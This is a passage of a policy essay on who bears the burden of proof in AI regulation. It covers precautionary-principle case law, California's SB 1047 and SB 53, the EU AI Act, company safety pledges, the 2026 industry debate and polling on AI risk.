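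Courts have mostly accepted that governments may act. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body held that a country can base its health policy on the views of a respected minority of scientists. But a country still needs some evidence. The European Union lost a similar dispute in 1998 over its ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle because it had no risk assessment that supported the ban.

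Courts have also given some support to a duty to act. An international tribunal found in 2011 that states sponsoring deep-sea mining must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania for failing to properly assess the dangers of an industrial site and tell the public about them. These are duties to investigate and take care, which a government could fulfil without stopping the activity.

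The evidence for a reversed burden is thin, as Druzin and colleagues concede. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2010, on Argentina's complaint about a pulp mill in Uruguay, that a precautionary approach might help in interpreting the treaty between the two countries but did not reverse the burden of proof. The clearest support comes from the World Charter for Nature, a 1982 resolution of the UN General Assembly, which says that activities should not proceed where their possible harms are not fully understood. A 1992 treaty on the North-East Atlantic came close to reversing the burden by requiring governments that wanted to keep the option of dumping radioactive waste at sea to report studies showing that it would cause no harm.

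Druzin and colleagues still think it logical to put the burden of proof on AI developers, and say that states should not authorise an AI product until people fully understand its potential harms. Read literally, this standard would keep almost any new technology off the market, including most medicines. It is best read as a proposal, because it goes well beyond what they show the law requires.

Their answer to cost-benefit arguments is more persuasive. Critics of precaution often rely on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose 2005 book *Laws of Fear* attacked the precautionary principle for ignoring the risks that precautions create. But Sunstein made an exception, which he calls the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for potentially catastrophic risks "to which probabilities cannot be assigned". For these risks he accepts a large margin of safety and asks regulators for less evidence.

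The exception is a problem for critics who refuse to estimate the probability of extinction by AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no such estimate is reliable enough to use, then AI looks like the kind of case Sunstein had in mind. Critics who want an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits would do better to offer a number. They could also deny that the catastrophe is a real possibility, but many critics have given up that position.

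Even then, Sunstein wants regulators to consider costs by choosing the cheapest way to reach their goal. The Rio Declaration also specifies "cost-effective" measures. Druzin and colleagues stress that this differs from asking whether the goal is worth its cost, but it still affects the choice between a pause and other policies. By the earlier calculation, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it removes about eighty times as much risk as a year of safety spending at 1% of GDP. A government following the Rio wording would therefore try safety spending before a pause, unless it thought that money couldn't buy enough safety in time.

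Druzin and colleagues also quote an ambassador from Vanuatu, Robert van Lierop, who spoke for small island states in the climate negotiations of 1991. Other governments wanted conclusive evidence of warming before they acted. He answered, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

### California drops "reasonable assurance"

California came closest to putting the burden of proof on developers by law, then gradually backed away. Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. It concerned "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

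*SB 1047* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as it stood that June. Before training, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2028 it could not legally have released the model without a certificate from an accredited auditor, so the default for the largest models would have been to wait. The committee nevertheless said that the bill created no licensing regime, and the certificate would indeed have come from a private auditor instead of the state.

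The committee also removed a "limited duty exemption", which would have freed a developer from most of the duties if it showed in advance that its model would lack dangerous abilities.

Wiener amended the bill again in August. Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence lawsuits, and dropped a planned new regulator. Developers would no longer have to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and would face civil fines only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. According to *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, many of the changes followed suggestions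 by Anthropic.

The change of one word greatly affects the burden of proof. Under "assurance", a developer has to be able to show that its model is safe enough, whereas under "care", the state has to show, if it sues, that the developer behaved less carefully than a reasonable company would have. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, reassured its opponents in his *Guide to SB 1047* that "No one ever has to 'prove' anything".

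The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that passed in August would have required developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before release and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, and a senior officer would have had to sign a statement assessing both the possible harms and the risk that the company's own protocol would fail to prevent them. Few companies had ever had to put that second assessment in writing for a public official.

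But the statement was due up to 30 days after release, when the public would already be using the model. A company that skipped its tests would have broken the law, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop it, but he could have fined it only if harm or an imminent threat followed. The largest fine for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million if that cost was $100 million.

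California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, but objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their abilities. He accepted that the state should take the danger seriously without further proof, but still wanted evidence that this particular rule fitted the danger. These positions are compatible, and they show that people who warn of AI risk can be relieved of the burden of proving it while those who propose a rule must still justify it.

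Exactly a year later Newsom signed a replacement, Senate Bill 53, which followed the advice of a group of experts he had convened. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented it as a way to build public trust while encouraging innovation. According to Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, the largest companies have to publish their safety protocols and report the most serious incidents, and employees who raise concerns get legal protection. The new law drops the earlier bill's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

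### If nobody produces any evidence

The European Union's AI Act does reverse the burden of proof, but on a narrower question. If a company trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and it may argue that its model is an exception. If it makes no argument, or its arguments are too weak, it must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can still sell the model.

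New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's Senate Bill 53.

A company can also take on the burden of proof through its own promises. Under the pledge that Anthropic dropped in February 2026, the company would have halted training if it failed to produce adequate safeguards. Its new policy relies on plans and risk reports, and does not commit the company to a pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

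The table applies the same test to each of these.

| Instrument | What developers must produce | What happens if they produce nothing |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 draft | Reasonable assurance of safety and, from 2028, an auditor's certificate | From 2028, they may not release the model |
| SB 1047 as passed, then vetoed | Tests, a published protocol, yearly audits and a signed statement after release | They break the law, but pay a civil fine only if there is harm or an imminent threat |
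| EU AI Act | Arguments that a very large model is an exception | The model counts as a systemic risk and they take on more duties |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and reports of serious incidents | They may be fined, but need no permission to release |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | They may be fined, but need no permission to release |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and strong public support | Nobody may build superintelligence |
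| Anthropic's policy before 2026 | Safeguards that match the model's abilities | The company stops training |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Plans and risk reports | The company may carry on if a rival is close behind |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The government has no legal means of enforcing it |

Under current laws, a company that stays silent faces fines or extra duties, but its silence does not keep its model off the market. The American laws shift the legal burden of proof, because the largest developers must now publish documents they could once have kept private or never written, but they do not change the default that a model may be released.

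The filings may still matter for later decisions. Before 2025 a critic could say there was no evidence of a dangerous incident, but nobody had a duty to report one. As reports arrive, their number and content become evidence. A company can also be embarrassed or sued if it ignores a safety framework it has published.

Three of the rows reverse the default completely, but Wiener weakened the June 2024 draft and Anthropic has replaced its old policy. The third, the Statement on Superintelligence, has no legal force. It requires "broad scientific consensus", which might take decades or never come, since the FRI's sceptics and worried participants hardly moved one another in eight weeks of discussion. By the earlier test, a person who counts only people alive now and puts p at 10% should reject even a one-year ban that made AI perfectly safe if the chance that it would never end were above about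 9%. At p = 50%, the same person could accept a chance of almost half. People who think the danger is great can therefore reasonably ask developers for proof, even if the proof may never come, while people who think it is small need any ban to have an end date.

### The argument of September 2026

By September 2026 the people asking for a slower pace included the heads of the leading companies. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on pace, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to the evaluators, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's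 suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

In 2021 Yampolskiy predicted the opposite. He compared AI companies to tobacco and oil companies, and saw no reason in history to expect an industry to support limits on itself. Executives may still have selfish reasons to want a common pace, since a leading company gains if everyone has to slow down together. Their support is therefore weak evidence of how large the danger is, but it makes it harder to dismiss the subject as a worry of outsiders.

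Evaluators inside the companies would reduce the information advantage that Weeramantry described. They would also shift the burden in decision, reversing the default, if a release required their signature, but not if they could only write reports.

Three days after the essay, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had held back its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He accepts that a company should wait when it finds a danger, but his approach leaves each company to judge its own evidence and to release by default if it finds none, much as drug companies did before 1938.

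President Trump rejected the premise, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). He later vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

None of these replies contains an estimate of the danger, of what a delay would achieve or of what would be lost by it. Trump appeals to confidence in a person and Zuckerberg to confidence in a company, though Zuckerberg offers an example in support. Opponents of slowing do have estimates to draw on, since economists and forecasters have given numbers, as Barnett did with his 2%, but their most powerful allies have not felt obliged to use them.

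The other common reply is competition. In his January 2025 order repealing Biden's AI policies, Trump promised to clear a path for the United States "to retain global leadership". The American Enterprise Institute's writer predicted that a moratorium would help China, delay innovation and empower bureaucracies. Such claims imply an estimate, which somebody could state, of how much risk one country's pause would remove or add if its rivals carried on. Cowen makes a similar point when he says that staying put isn't an option. But in Gan's example a leader could pause alone for up to a year without losing its place, and critics who cite competition with China rarely say how long a lead they think the United States has.

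Supporters of slowing AI development often avoid numbers too. Anyone who demands proof of safety doesn't need to estimate p, and "until it is safe" hides the question of how safe is enough, just as "we must win" hides the question of how much risk is worth taking.

On 29 September Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the agreement morally binding. He had rejected guardrails two weeks earlier, so his agreement that companies should have their controls checked is a small shift in the burden of proof in argument. However, no company has to show the government anything before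 a release.

### What the public wants proved

In opinion polls, the public puts the burden of proof on developers more firmly than any law does. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They add that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the finding. About 60% had also backed the institute's call for a six-month pause in 2023.

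The institute campaigns for the policy it asked about, and the proposition leaves out what people would lose by waiting. Many who agree with it might hesitate if the question included a delayed cure for cancer or a Chinese lead in AI. The word "safe" also makes the proposition easy to agree with.

In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. More people seem to want proof of safety than fear extinction, though the comparison is rough because the polls are from different years and asked different people. These views are compatible, since a person can think a disaster unlikely and still believe that the company taking the risk should have to justify it, as people do with airlines.

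The burden of proof has moved furthest in debate. In 2015 Ng could compare worry about AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars without having to argue further. In 2024 a governor who vetoed a safety bill still wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. People who deny all danger now have to defend that view, but those who accept the danger can still oppose a delay with just a remark about China. The burden has also moved in law, though mostly by requiring the largest companies to publish what they do.

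In actual decisions, the burden of proof has hardly moved. Companies have stopped work when they had evidence of a specific failure, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, so somebody had to find a danger first. A government that wanted to change this without a ban could copy the American drug law of 1938. A developer would file its test results 60 days before releasing a powerful model, and could release it unless the regulator objected. For someone who puts p at 10% and counts only people alive now, delaying a superintelligence for 60 days would be worthwhile if it removed about 0.11 percentage points of risk. Delaying an ordinary model would do far less harm, and a company could file while finishing the product.
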